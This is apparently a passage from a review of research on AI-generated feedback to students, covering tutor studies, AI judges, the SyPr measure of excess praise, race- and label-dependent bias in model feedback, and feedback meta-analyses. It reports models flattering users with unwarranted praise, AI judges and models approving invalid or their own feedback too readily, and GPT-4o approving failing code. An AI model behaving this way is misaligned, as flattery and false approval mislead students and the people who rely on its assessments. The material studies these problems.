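On all five assignments, students used more of the misconception tutor's comments than the baseline tutor's, by 9 to 21 percentage points. They were less consistently better at applying them correctly. On the first assignment, average SuccScore was 56% with the misconception tutor and 26% with the baseline tutor, but on the fourth it was 56% and 60%. The tutors ran in different years with different students, so the prompt may not explain all of these differences. SuccScore was also higher when a comment gave the answer away (for the baseline tutor, 68% against 51% when it didn't),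 probably because students copied the answer, so a high score can mean that the student did less of the thinking.

The researchers also examined which comments students found helpful, using 3,869 optional ratings on a five-point scale. They counted the top two ratings as "helpful" and fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a helpful rating as a weighted sum of the comment's features. RelScore had a weight of 0.434. If every sentence in a comment influenced the student's edit, the odds of a helpful rating were therefore about 1.5 times (e^0.434) those for a comment the student ignored, with the other features held equal. The weights for SuccScore and guidance were 0.176 and 0.349. Mistake identification had a weight of −0.524, which lowers the odds by about 40%.

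Niousha and colleagues suggest that students like comments that guide them to the next step and dislike comments that only point out a mistake. This is plausible, and it would be a problem for a tutor that learned from ratings, but the evidence is weak. At least 94% of each tutor's comments identified a mistake, so the comparison depends on the few that did not, and the result is one p-value of 0.038 in a model with ten features.

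The evidence is also weak for the paper's claim that students' use of feedback predicts ratings better than teaching quality does. On a common measure of fit, where 0 means no improvement over a model with no features, the two use scores alone reached 0.0047 and the teaching dimensions alone reached 0.0048. Together they reached only 0.0064, leaving nearly all the variation in ratings unexplained.

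### AI judges that approve too much

High scores for AI feedback often come from another AI model, which can itself be too generous. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check AI comments on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the comments that human experts judged valid, but rejected fewer than 25% of those the experts judged invalid.

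This can make a mediocre tutor look excellent. Suppose that 80% of a tutor's comments are valid, and that the judge accepts 96% of the valid comments and 75% of the invalid ones. The judge will then report that

0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.918,

or about 92%, are valid. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), GPT-4.1 labelled 92.5% of 442 hints helpful and only 2.0% incorrect. The hints may really have been that good, but a judge like those in the Singapore-led study could have given much the same figure if a fifth of them were bad. Niousha and colleagues did check their judge against two people, though on only 20 interactions, and its agreement with them on the teaching dimensions was moderate.

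Models can be especially generous when rating their own feedback. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, compared comments by OpenAI's o1 with comments by nine teaching assistants on students' explanations of short programs. Human raters gave o1's comments a higher average score than the assistants' comments, and o1 rated its own comments higher still. The study's five criteria reward a comment for acknowledging what the student got right, but include no separate criterion for excessive praise.

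### A prompt that forbids praise

One classroom experiment included a prompt that explicitly banned praise. Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, randomly varied the comments GPT-4o wrote in an online web development course. For each assignment, a student got one of three kinds of comment or none. Everyone also saw the ordinary error messages.

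Only the "diagnostic" prompt included the words "no praise". It asked for up to three problems without fixes. The "general" prompt asked for up to three problems with fixes and banned filler, while the "single-issue" prompt asked for one problem with a fix in a "short, kind" comment. The table compares feedback from these prompts with error messages alone. The solution rates cover 3,383 student-assignment pairs. The other columns are converted from the paper's statistical models and cover only the pairs solved within 30 minutes.

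| Comment | Solved | Time to solve | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | – | – |
| General | 98.7% | 11% less | 16% fewer |
| Single-issue (kind) | 98.5% | 19% less | 9% fewer |
| Diagnostic (no praise) | 99.2% | 18% less | 18% fewer |

Almost everyone solved the assignments under every condition, so there was little room for feedback to raise the solution rate. The kind prompt and the no-praise prompt saved about the same amount of time. Students made fewer attempts under the no-praise prompt, but it also allowed more problems per comment and left out the fixes, so the difference can't be attributed to the ban on praise. The ban may have changed nothing, since the paper's sample comments contain no praise in any of the three formats.

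Students rated 31 of GPT-4o's comments "Poor". When the researchers read those comments, they found seven cases of false approval, in which GPT-4o reported no problem although the tests were failing. The failing tests gave students a reason to doubt these comments. More often, in 12 cases, GPT-4o criticized code that followed the course's own examples.

### Style and understanding

Tests are least able to check praise for readability. *CodeStylist* (Dickey, Vento and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4o tool that compares a student's code with a course's rules on matters such as naming, comments and layout. Eighteen teaching staff at Purdue University tried it on code of their choice and estimated, on average, that 60.7% of its feedback was correct. That figure doesn't separate invented faults from missed ones, and the researchers didn't count how often the tool praised code.

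Researchers have measured how often models approve broken code, but very little research measures how often they praise student code that runs but is badly written. The evidence of over-positive feedback is therefore stronger for essays, where several studies have compared AI marks and comments with teachers' on the same work.

Working code also doesn't show that its author could write it again. Chen and colleagues describe a trial by Pankiewicz and Baker in which 81% of the students who had GPT-4o's help with error messages rated it very or extremely useful. On a later test without the AI, they finished faster than the control group but did not score significantly higher. In another trial, by Zhou and colleagues, 257 students worked on C# tasks, half of them with GPT-4 feedback. That half did better while they had the feedback, but almost all of the advantage disappeared once the researchers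 withdrew it.

*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the structured-feedback experiment, looked at project work that students did without direct AI comments. Students who had received AI feedback on earlier exercises in the same part of the course solved 95.6% of the project steps, compared with 98.1% for the rest. This gap may reflect which students received the feedback rather than any harm it did. Students chose whether to switch it on, and it appeared only after a wrong answer, so those who received it were more likely to be struggling already.

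## Measuring excess praise, and how it changes with the student described

To do more than count compliments, Vennemeyer and colleagues built SyPr (from "sycophantic praise"), a method that estimates how much praise a reply contains and how much was warranted. Their formula for excess praise uses both quantities.

### How SyPr works

A language model goes through the reply sentence by sentence. It decides whether each sentence contains praise, whether the praise is for the person, the process or the outcome, and how intense it is on a seven-point scale. The researchers convert the intensity to a number from 0 to 1. "Yes, that's correct" is at the bottom of the scale, and "that's brave and wonderful" is at the top. Sympathy and encouragement ("Keep trying") don't count. Observed praise, P, is the sum of the intensities, added up separately for person, process and outcome praise:

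P = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k

where m₁ to m_k are the intensities of the sentences with that kind of praise.

Warranted praise depends on two estimates, both between 0 and 1. V is the quality of what the user wrote: 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, or a score from a rubric for a piece of reasoning. E is the score one would expect from that person on that sort of task. GPT-5.4 estimated E from a description of the person and four sample questions. The difference, Δ = V − E, shows how far the work beats or misses expectations. The fitted formula for warranted praise, W, is

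W = 3.22 × σ(−1.34 + 4.23Δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Warranted praise therefore rises as the work improves relative to expectations, but levels off below 3.22. The researchers chose the shape of the curve and fitted its three numbers to human judgements about which replies praised too much. The same curve fit all three kinds of praise.

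The table shows the formula's results for a school mathematics problem, using GPT-5.4's estimates that a five-year-old would get 5% of such problems right and a mathematics professor 99%.

| Who answered | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 3.01 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics professor | 0.69 | 0.01 |

A child's wrong answer warrants nearly as much praise as a professor's right one.

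The last step subtracts warranted from observed praise and ignores negative results:

excess = max(0, P − W).

The SyPr score is a weighted sum of excess person, process and outcome praise, with weights between 0.15 and 0.33. The researchers fitted the formula so that acceptable replies score close to 0 and excessive ones above 0.05.

For example, the uniforms paragraph deserved 4 out of 10, so V is 0.4. If E is 0.5 for a fourteen-year-old, Δ is −0.1 and W is 0.47 for each kind of praise. The flattering reply called the paragraph compelling and nearly perfect, which might count as outcome praise of 1.0, and the student a gifted writer, which might count as person praise of 0.9. The excess is then 0.53 for outcome praise and 0.43 for person praise. Even if both carried the lowest weight, 0.15, the score would be 0.14, well above 0.05. The corrective reply's "that's a good habit" might count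 as process praise of 0.3, which is less than 0.47, so its score is 0.

If a doctoral student with an E of 0.95 had written the same paragraph, W would fall to 0.08, and "that's a good habit" would exceed it by 0.22. For a seven-year-old with an E of 0.1, W would be 1.55, and even the flattering reply would score 0, although its claim that the evidence made the case hard to resist would still be false. SyPr doesn't capture this because it measures how much praise there is, not whether the praise is true. It also can't detect missing criticism, so the reply "4/10. Add more detail" scores 0 whoever wrote the paragraph.

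### Does it match human judgement?

Two of the researchers labelled the praise in 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as warranted or excessive. They fitted the formula to about two-thirds of these replies and tested it on the rest. They measured its success by AUROC, which is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen reply labelled excessive a higher score than a randomly chosen reply labelled warranted, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect method would get 1.

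The researchers also asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, to label replies. The teachers received a definition of praise but no training in the method.

| Method | AUROC, researchers' labels | AUROC, teachers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as a general judge | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Earlier measure of social sycophancy | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Amount of praise alone | 0.851 | 0.758 |
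| SyPr | 0.919 | 0.843 |

The general judge saw the whole conversation and a rubric for excessive praise, and gave each reply a single score from 1 to 5. Adding up the praise sentence by sentence did much better. Measured against the researchers' labels, this accounts for about two-thirds of SyPr's lead over the judge, and adjusting for the person and the work accounts for the rest. The adjustment helped even less when the researchers fitted the formula to one model's replies and tested it on the other's, raising the AUROC by only 0.014 for GPT-5.4 and 0.030 for Claude. A developer who only needs a rough way to detect flattery could get most of SyPr's advantage by measuring praise without the adjustment.

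The teachers' labels are the fairer test of the formula because it was not fitted to them. But there were only two teachers, and they agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58. Their average agreement with the researchers was 0.45. The researchers had agreed with each other at 0.74, presumably because they shared a view of what they were looking for. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that how much praise is too much is a value judgement, since a primary school might reasonably want more than a law firm, and they designed the formula so that others could refit it to their own judgements.

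### More praise where no answer is right

The researchers tested four models on 13,200 combinations of user and message. The users ranged from a five-year-old to a professor, and either stated who they were or implied it in a short conversation. The messages were answers to mathematics, chemistry and economics questions, moral reasoning, and statements that sound profound but mean little, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena".

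SyPr flagged excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Alibaba's Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Praise of any kind appeared in 68% to 88% of replies. Claude praised users more often than GPT-5.4 did, but SyPr flagged its praise as excessive less often. Human labels gave Claude the higher rate of excessive praise, 18.6% compared with 17.0% for GPT-5.4, so it is unclear which of the two flatters more.

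The subject made a bigger difference than the model. The next table shows how often the researchers, reading replies themselves, judged the praise excessive.

| Message | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics question | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Chemistry question | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| School mathematics problem | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| Would-be profound statement | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |

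SyPr found a similar gap, flagging 53.9% of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning and 41.9% of Claude's, but only 1.3% of Claude's on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. Longer replies could explain some of this, since observed praise is summed over sentences, but the human judges saw the gap too, and they weren't summing anything. Mathematics is an exception, with 17.0% of Claude's replies flagged, so having a checkable answer doesn't always prevent excess praise.

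When the models praised users for completing a task or getting an answer right, the praise was seldom excessive. Excessive praise was most often for insight, with the models calling ordinary remarks nuanced, sophisticated or profound. In one of the researchers' examples, a therapist gave a shallow answer to a moral question, and Claude said most people wouldn't arrive at it naturally.

None of the messages was a student essay. An essay's argument is more like moral reasoning than a chemistry question, because a reader has to judge its quality. If the pattern carries over to student work, students have most reason to doubt praise for depth and originality, and more reason to trust "this calculation is right". Nobody has yet tested this by using SyPr on marked student work.

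Adding "What do you think?" to a message raised the rate of excessive praise in every model. Qwen's rate rose the most, from 20.4% to 37.7%. Students do much the same when they paste in a draft and ask for an opinion. (GPT-5.4's reported rates of 7.1% without the question and 15.2% with it don't fit an overall rate of 15.1%, since each version made up half of the test.) Other experiments have tested remarks such as "I wrote this" or "I like this".

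Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that the models' praise hardly varied with how much the situation warranted. They sorted the exchanges into ten groups by warranted praise, combining all three kinds. Average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but GPT-5.4's observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The finding is convincing at the low end, where poor work got almost the same treatment as average work, similar to the compression of essay marks. But the figures don't show that models praise outstanding work too little, because the human judges said only whether praise was excessive, never whether there was too little. If a reply contained 2 units of acceptable praise, a formula that allowed 3 would fit this judgement just as well as one that allowed 8.

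### The same essay with a different student

SyPr allows more praise for people with lower expected accuracy, so its results depend heavily on that estimate. For a mathematics professor answering economics questions, GPT-5.4 estimated 72% accuracy from a one-line description but 22% from a conversation that only implied the profession. Under the lower estimate, a right answer would warrant almost twice as much praise.

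Expectations can also come from stereotypes. *Marked Pedagogies*, by Mei Tan, Lena Phalen and Dorottya Demszky of Stanford University, tested this with 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-shaped hill on Mars is natural. Four models from 2024 or earlier commented on every essay: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

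The basic prompt told the model to act as a middle-school English teacher and write comments that would best address the student's needs. The researchers then ran the same essays again with one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class". The twelve descriptions covered race, sex, attainment, motivation, learning disability and status as an English language learner.

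To find out how the comments changed, the researchers compared how often each word appeared. In an invented example, "great" appears 300 times in 100,000 words of feedback to students described as Black, and 200 times in 100,000 words to students described as white. The odds of a word being "great" are 300 to 99,700 in the first set and 200 to 99,800 in the second. The log-odds ratio is

ln(300 / 99,700) − ln(200 / 99,800) = 0.41.

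A ratio of 0 means the word was equally common in both. To judge whether 0.41 could be chance, we divide it by its standard error, which is roughly the square root of 1/300 + 1/200, or 0.09. This gives a z-score of about 4.5. The researchers kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. They also adjusted each count using the word's frequency in both sets together, to keep rare words from producing extreme ratios. Among thousands of words, some would pass by luck, so the researchers kept only those that passed for more than one model. They then listed the top 20 for each description.

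The table gives some of these words. Its last column shows what share of the feedback's words came from the list of 20 words that had become more common, first without a description of the student and then with one. The shares leave out common words such as "the" and words about the essay topic.

| Description (and comparison) | More common | Less common | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-achieving (high-achieving) | should, spelling, error, vague | consider, compelling, nuanced | 10.6% → 13.0% |
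| English learner (no description) | vocabulary, verb, mistake | evidence, argument, claim | 4.9% → 8.7% |
| Learning disability (no description) | great, let's, easier, shorter | reasoning, analysis, specific | 3.3% → 6.6% |
| Black (white) | great, excellent, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar | 1.0% → 2.9% |
| Hispanic (white) | English, vocabulary, cultural, family | evidence, reasoning, counterargument | 1.7% → 3.7% |
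| Asian (white) | respect, academic, culture, great | evidence, claim, vague, unclear | 2.4% → 3.9% |
| Female (male) | love, wonderful, empathy | specific, explain, data | 6.1% → 6.7% |
| Unmotivated (motivated) | great, love, let's, why, explain | clarity, structure, grammatical | 5.8% → 10.1% |

Some increase in the last column is expected, because the researchers chose the words for being more common in that feedback. The size of the increase is more informative. It is large for a student described as unmotivated and slight for one described as female.

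Some comments were strange. GPT-4o told a student described as Asian to "show self-respect" by capitalizing "I". GPT-3.5 wrote to a student described as female about the benefits of community service for "girls like us".

### Extra praise or missing criticism?

The researchers report both positive feedback bias (more praise) and feedback withholding bias (less criticism) for every description in the table except low-achieving and English learner. The word lists support that conclusion better for some descriptions than for others.

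For students described as Black, the word list supports this well, because "great", "excellent" and "powerful" became more common and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" became rarer. The list for students described as Hispanic has hardly any praise in it. The closest word to a compliment is "polished", which the models tended to use in advice on how the writing should sound. That list is much better evidence of missing criticism, because comments on language replaced comments on reasoning. The feedback to students described as unmotivated was certainly warmer, but it also used "why", "specific" and "explain" more often, so it may have been more demanding about their arguments. The researchers read the words in context but didn't count how many comments praised the essay or pointed out a given fault, and only such a count could settle these cases.

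The comparison also can't show which version of the feedback was right, because the models may have given too much praise to students described as Black or too little to those described as white. The models' default comments were not flattering. Over a tenth of their words were on the list of words typical of feedback to low achievers, and Tan told The Hechinger Report that they were rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

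Some of the effect may come from the prompt, because asking for feedback suited to the student's needs and then mentioning race implies that race is relevant. Even describing the student as white raised the share of words from the Black list by about a third. When the researchers gave only a first name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the changes were smaller and less consistent. A student who pastes an essay into a chatbot without further details should see less of this bias than the table suggests. But a school platform might automatically pass on a student's attainment or disability status, and those descriptions had some of the largest effects.

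### The same bias in teachers

Both terms come from research on people. Harber (1998), in *Feedback to Minorities*, asked white undergraduates to comment on an essay that they believed a Black or a white fellow student had written. They criticized it less when they thought the writer was Black, but only in comments on content, not on mechanics such as spelling. A second experiment found the same. Spelling is either right or wrong, so the commenter has little room to be lenient. Vennemeyer and colleagues' models were likewise more restrained about chemistry than about morals.

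Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* describes a later experiment in which Harber's team asked 113 white teachers at middle and high schools in the New York area to comment on a poor essay. The teachers believed that the student would receive their comments. They gave more praise and less criticism if they thought the writer was Black or Latino. Only teachers who lacked support from colleagues and administrators showed this bias when they thought the writer was Black, but support made no difference when they thought the writer was Latino.

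Excess praise is easier to identify in these experiments than in the Stanford study, because Harber's team wrote the essay to be bad. The Stanford researchers used real essays of varying quality, some of which must have deserved their compliments.

*The conflicted language of interracial feedback* (Reeves, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest human parallel to the AI word lists. White undergraduates commented online on a poorly written essay, supposedly by either a Black or a white student. When the writer was supposedly Black, the comments contained more praise, more encouragement to pursue a career involving writing, simpler vocabulary, and more personal pronouns and positive emotion words. In the AI feedback, "we" and "our" were typical of comments to students described as Black, "love" of comments to students described as female or unmotivated, and simplified language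 of comments to students described as having a learning disability.

The models' feedback only partly matches the human pattern. For students described as Black, the models mentioned spelling and grammar less often, whereas Harber's undergraduates were lenient only about content. For students described as Hispanic, the models criticized language more. The models' feedback also differs from the feedback withholding bias that Croft and Schmader described in 2012, in which Canadian students criticized Indigenous writers less than white ones but praised both groups about equally.

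Harber's review, *The model of threat-infused intergroup feedback* (2023), attributes the human bias mainly to racial anxiety, white people's worry that they will reveal a prejudice to others or to themselves. Praise relieves this worry. The explanation fits the finding that well-supported teachers treated Black and white writers alike, but not the finding that support made no difference with Latino writers. It also can't apply directly to a language model, which has no reputation to protect. Tan's explanation, in The Hechinger Report, is that models pick up biases from what people write. That is likely, but the study did not test it, and models could also have learned a preference for gentle replies from the people who choose between replies in preference training.

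### When adapting the tone is good teaching

Teachers may have good reason to treat students differently, since a discouraged student may need to hear what went well before hearing what didn't. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, accepts that a teacher might reasonably lead with encouragement or concentrate on grammar. She argues that a teacher decides this case by case, from knowledge of the individual, while a model treats everyone with the same label alike. This is a fair criticism of the models, but it somewhat overstates how much teachers rely on knowing the student. The teachers in Harber's experiments had never met the student, and they too changed their comments based on a label.

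There is also evidence that positive words help. Park (2024), in *Positive feedback as a lever to boost students STEM outcomes*, compared university students who got only their exam score with students who also got a message that they had done well. The message strengthened students' sense of belonging and their confidence in their ability, especially among students from racial and ethnic minorities. Because the message was added to a score and didn't replace criticism, the result supports adding warmth to feedback but not leaving out corrections.

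Two groups of researchers told students what was wrong with their essays and varied the message that accompanied the criticism. Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999), in *The mentor's dilemma*, gave Black and white undergraduates detailed and largely negative comments. Adding general praise worked less well than adding a message that the reviewer had high standards and believed the student could meet them. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, tried a similar message with seventh-graders who had received critical comments from their own teacher. The message made students more likely to revise their essays in one experiment and improved the final drafts in another, and the effects were generally stronger among Black students.

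This suggests judging adapted feedback by removing the greeting, the praise and the "let's", then checking whether the same faults and repairs remain. GPT-4o's comment to a student described as unmotivated passes because it still asks for evidence: "Interesting start! Let's try to use evidence from the article to support this point." The model's comment to a student described as learning-disabled does worse. It praised a great start to the argument and suggested splitting a sentence into shorter ones, which may be sound advice but doesn't improve the argument. If the writer of the uniforms paragraph got only that sort of comment, they would shorten their sentences but still claim that Northfield's grades "prove" that uniforms work.

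Comments without praise can fail in the same way. GPT-4o told a student described as low-achieving to correct "loooked" to "looked". Students described as English language learners got more corrections like this. Many English language learners do need help with their English, but the models were giving feedback on the same essays with the same mistakes, so the label caused the shift from comments about evidence to comments about verbs.

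## Meta-analyses of feedback, and why some feedback lowers performance

Commenting on a student's verbs instead of the evidence, or complimenting the work instead of criticizing it, does harm only if feedback affects what students do next. Psychologists have been measuring that effect for about a century, and in some of their experiments people who got feedback did worse than people who got none. Hundreds of results conflict, so researchers use meta-analysis, which combines many studies statistically.

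They collect the studies that meet set criteria, convert each result into an effect size such as d, and average the effect sizes. A large study counts for more than a small one because luck affects its result less. The usual weight is 1/v, where v is the variance of the study's effect size, meaning how much the result would vary if researchers repeated the study with new people. For k studies,

pooled d = (d₁/v₁ + … + d_k/v_k) / (1/v₁ + … + 1/v_k).

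When two groups are the same size, v is roughly 4 divided by the total number of people. Suppose d is 0.2 in a study of 200 students and 0.8 in a study of 40. The variances are 0.02 and 0.1, so the weights are 50 and 10, and the pooled d is 0.30, compared with a simple average of 0.50.

Statisticians call this a fixed-effect model because it treats both studies as estimates of one true effect. But feedback may help more with spelling than with gymnastics. Many researchers therefore use a random-effects model, which adds the variance of the true effects to each study's v. If that variance is 0.06, the weights in the example become 12.5 and 6.25, and the pooled d rises to 0.40. Small studies gain influence, which matters if they also have the biggest effects.

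### An average of 0.41, with more than a third of effects negative

The best-known meta-analysis of feedback is Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996). It included 131 studies that measured performance, had a control group and at least ten participants, and changed nothing besides the feedback. The studies had 12,652 participants and 23,663 observations, because some people performed more than once. They gave 607 effect sizes, each comparing people who received feedback with people who did not.

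The average effect size (d) was 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 66% of those who didn't. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the group that received feedback did worse.

Ten invented effect sizes show how both can be true:

−0.5, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8

Four of the ten effect sizes are negative, but the average is still 0.41 because the gains are larger than the losses. Similarly, if effect sizes follow a bell curve with an average of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 1, about 34% of them are below zero.

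Chance can explain some of the negative results, since a small study can come out negative even when the feedback helps, but a rough calculation shows that it can't explain all of them. The 607 comparisons averaged 39 observations each (23,663 in total), or about 20 per group. With groups of that size, a true effect of 0.41 would come out negative about 10% of the time. With only ten people per group, the figure would be about 18%. Kluger and DeNisi also concluded that sampling error could not explain the harmful cases.

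Kluger and DeNisi's finding contradicted what most psychologists believed. *Feedback Interventions* (1998), a short restatement of their work, traces that belief to two people. Edward Thorndike supplied the first theoretical arguments for feedback in 1913 with his law of effect. Under this law, feedback about success rewards correct behaviour and strengthens it, and feedback about failure punishes incorrect behaviour and weakens it, so both should improve performance. In 1956 Ammons reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that feedback increases both learning and motivation.

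Ammons's review described a device by Sidney Pressey that let students check their answers to multiple-choice questions immediately, and it repeated Pressey's conclusion that the device usually helped. But it left out his report that the device made some learning worse, including the learning of Russian vocabulary. Ammons also treated people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance, which is the same mistake as judging a chatbot's comments by how much students enjoy them.

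### Good news and bad news

Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that, on average, information about failure affects performance differently from information about success. By their account, the harmful cases are not explained by people hearing that they had done badly, or by people hearing that they had done well and then no longer trying. Their meta-analysis therefore does not show that criticism works better than praise.

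Positive and negative feedback may work differently even if their average effects are similar. Kluger and DeNisi suggest that people respond to feedback through two systems at once. The more someone's result exceeds the standard, the more pleasant the feedback feels and the more their thoughts wander from the task. The further the result is from the standard in either direction, the more aroused they become and the more they think about the task. For example, pleasantness might help with creative work while arousal gets in the way, and the effects could cancel out in an average over many kinds of task. Kluger and DeNisi present this as an initial explanation that still needed testing.

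Positive feedback in this research also isn't the same as over-positive feedback, because positive feedback can be accurate. Comparing positive with negative feedback therefore can't show what happens when the positive feedback is false.

### Feedback intervention theory

Kluger and DeNisi explain the harmful cases with feedback intervention theory. The theory assumes that people regulate their behaviour by comparing feedback with a goal or standard and trying to reduce any gap they notice. Because attention is limited, a gap affects behaviour only if the person attends to it. Feedback affects behaviour by changing what people attend to.

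The theory arranges what people can attend to in a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest level is the details of the task, where people work out how to do it (Kluger and DeNisi call this task learning). The middle level is the task itself, where people compare their performance with the goal and decide how hard to try (task motivation). The highest level is meta-task processes, which include thoughts about the self, such as whether one is clever or what the teacher thinks. The benefit of feedback falls as attention moves up the hierarchy, from the task towards the self.

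The replies to the uniforms paragraph illustrate each level. "What else changed there that year?" directs the student to a detail of the argument. A bare "4/10" directs attention to the task as a whole and shows that the result falls short, but not how to improve it. "You are clearly a gifted writer" and "Careless" both direct attention to the student, which is one reason to doubt that harshness alone makes a reply better than a flattering one.

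Attention to the self can lower performance by using up mental capacity that the task requires and by producing emotions that can interfere with the work. It can also replace the goal of doing the task well with the goal of protecting or improving one's self-image. For example, a student who has just heard that they are gifted might avoid a difficult revision in case it goes badly.

In Kluger and DeNisi's theory, the extra motivation from attention to the self can improve performance on simple tasks, because these leave capacity to spare. They expect such attention to work similarly to an audience, which psychologists have found tends to improve people's performance on tasks they find easy and worsen it on tasks they find hard.

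Directing students' attention to details doesn't always help either. Hattie and Timperley, drawing on the theory, warn that very specific feedback on minor points can keep students from thinking about the larger task. A student can correct every comma in the uniforms paragraph without considering the details that matter for the argument.

### Which kinds of feedback did worse

Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory by comparing effect sizes across studies with different features. The table gives their main results as Hattie and Timperley reproduce them, with one label corrected. The results cover 470 effects, which have an average d of 0.38, and 32% of them are negative. The number of effects behind each figure is in brackets.

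| Feature of the feedback or task | d when present or high | d when absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct solution | 0.43 (114) | 0.25 (197) |
| Shows change since earlier attempts | 0.55 (50) | 0.28 (380) |
| Contains praise | 0.09 (80) | 0.34 (358) |
| Is designed to discourage | −0.14 (49) | 0.33 (388) |
| Comes from a computer | 0.41 (87) | 0.23 (337) |
| Threatens self-esteem | 0.08 (102) | 0.47 (170) |
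| Concerns a very complex task | 0.03 (107) | 0.55 (114) |
| Comes with a difficult goal | 0.51 (37) | 0.30 (373) |

The label in the top row has been corrected. Hattie and Timperley describe the row as comparing feedback on correct answers with feedback on incorrect ones, and conclude that feedback works better when it concerns what a student got right. The original analysis compared feedback that included the correct solution with feedback that did not. The mistake matters because it turns evidence for telling people how to fix their errors into apparent evidence for positive feedback.

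Feedback with praise had a d of 0.09, so on average it was barely better than no feedback. Hattie and Timperley write that "no praise" had the greater impact, which is easy to misread. The 0.34 in the same row is for feedback without praise, and students who got no comment were in the control group.

Discouraging feedback did worse than praise and was the only kind in the table with a negative average. Kluger and DeNisi explain both results by arguing that praise and destructive criticism draw attention to the self. But a discouraging comment is different from an accurate comment about failure. "The Northfield example doesn't prove this yet" is negative feedback, but nobody would write it to discourage the student.

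These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody randomly assigned studies to include praise. Researchers who used praise may also have chosen younger participants or harder tasks, which could explain part of the difference between 0.09 and 0.34. Every other row has the same limitation. Kluger and DeNisi also inferred what people were attending to from the wording and setting of the feedback. The pattern fits their theory but is only an indirect test of it, and they called the theory preliminary.

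The figure for computers may not apply to chatbots. In feedback intervention theory, a computer is a good source of feedback because it gives people less reason to think about how they appear to someone else. But the computers in studies from before 1996 mostly did things like marking an answer right or wrong. A chatbot that calls the student a gifted writer draws the student's attention back to the self. In the Trento study, seven language models praised all 35 lesson designs without being asked to.

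Feedback had almost no average effect on very complex tasks. This should also worry anyone who gives feedback on essays, because writing a persuasive argument is more complex than most laboratory tasks. Kluger and DeNisi note the irony that the people who probably most need feedback benefit least from it. They advise giving feedback only alongside clear goals, which keep attention on the task, and testing whether it works before relying on it.

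### Feedback about the self

Hattie and Timperley reached a similar conclusion in 2007 from a much wider collection of research. They distinguish four kinds of feedback and consider feedback about the self the least effective. A comment such as "Good girl" contains nothing about the goal, the student's progress or the next step. They include this kind of feedback in their model only because teachers use it so often, frequently in place of more useful kinds.

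They also think that praise weakens the feedback around it. "Good boy, that is correct" contains useful information about the task, but in their view the compliment dilutes it. If they are right, adding a paragraph of praise makes good advice less effective, even if the advice is complete. Their evidence for this is fairly thin, though. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues and by Yeager and colleagues, students responded better to criticism when it came with a warm message about high standards, which connects the student with the task.

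Hattie and Timperley make a similar exception. They separate praise that draws attention to the self from praise for effort, engagement or the way someone did the task, which they say can increase confidence and so improve later work. Most of the research they summarise doesn't separate the two. They give an average effect of 0.14 for praise across 11 meta-analyses, and one meta-analysis of teachers' praise found 0.12. Those averages combine "You're so clever" with comments about a student's method, so they can't show how much better the second kind is.

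Only a small part of their review covers unearned praise. According to the research they cite, undeserved feedback about success makes students less certain of what led to the success. This can encourage self-handicapping, in which people create an excuse for failure in advance, for instance by not studying. The student who got 9 out of 10 for the uniforms paragraph can't tell what to repeat, because nothing in the paragraph earned the mark.

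In Hattie and Timperley's account, the effects of positive and negative feedback depend on the circumstances, so "correct more, praise less" is too simple a rule. Criticism is of little use without information about what to do next. Positive feedback makes people more likely to return to an activity and to report interest in it. It also seems to motivate people more than negative feedback on tasks they want to do, while negative feedback seems to motivate them more on tasks they have to do. Hattie and Timperley suspect that this advantage of criticism is short-lived, because people may later avoid the task.

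### More information, larger effects

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) redid the calculations in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, using the individual studies behind 32 earlier meta-analyses. They kept only studies that took place in educational settings and had usable data, which left 435 studies with about 61,000 participants and 994 effect sizes. A random-effects model gave an average d of 0.55, with 17% of the effects negative. After they removed 35 extreme results, the average fell to 0.48.

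Some of those extreme results came from a meta-analysis of music as a reward, which included effect sizes above 10. An effect of 10 would mean the two groups' averages were ten standard deviations apart, which is not credible for any classroom method. Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out how the author had obtained some of these figures, and the author didn't reply when they asked.

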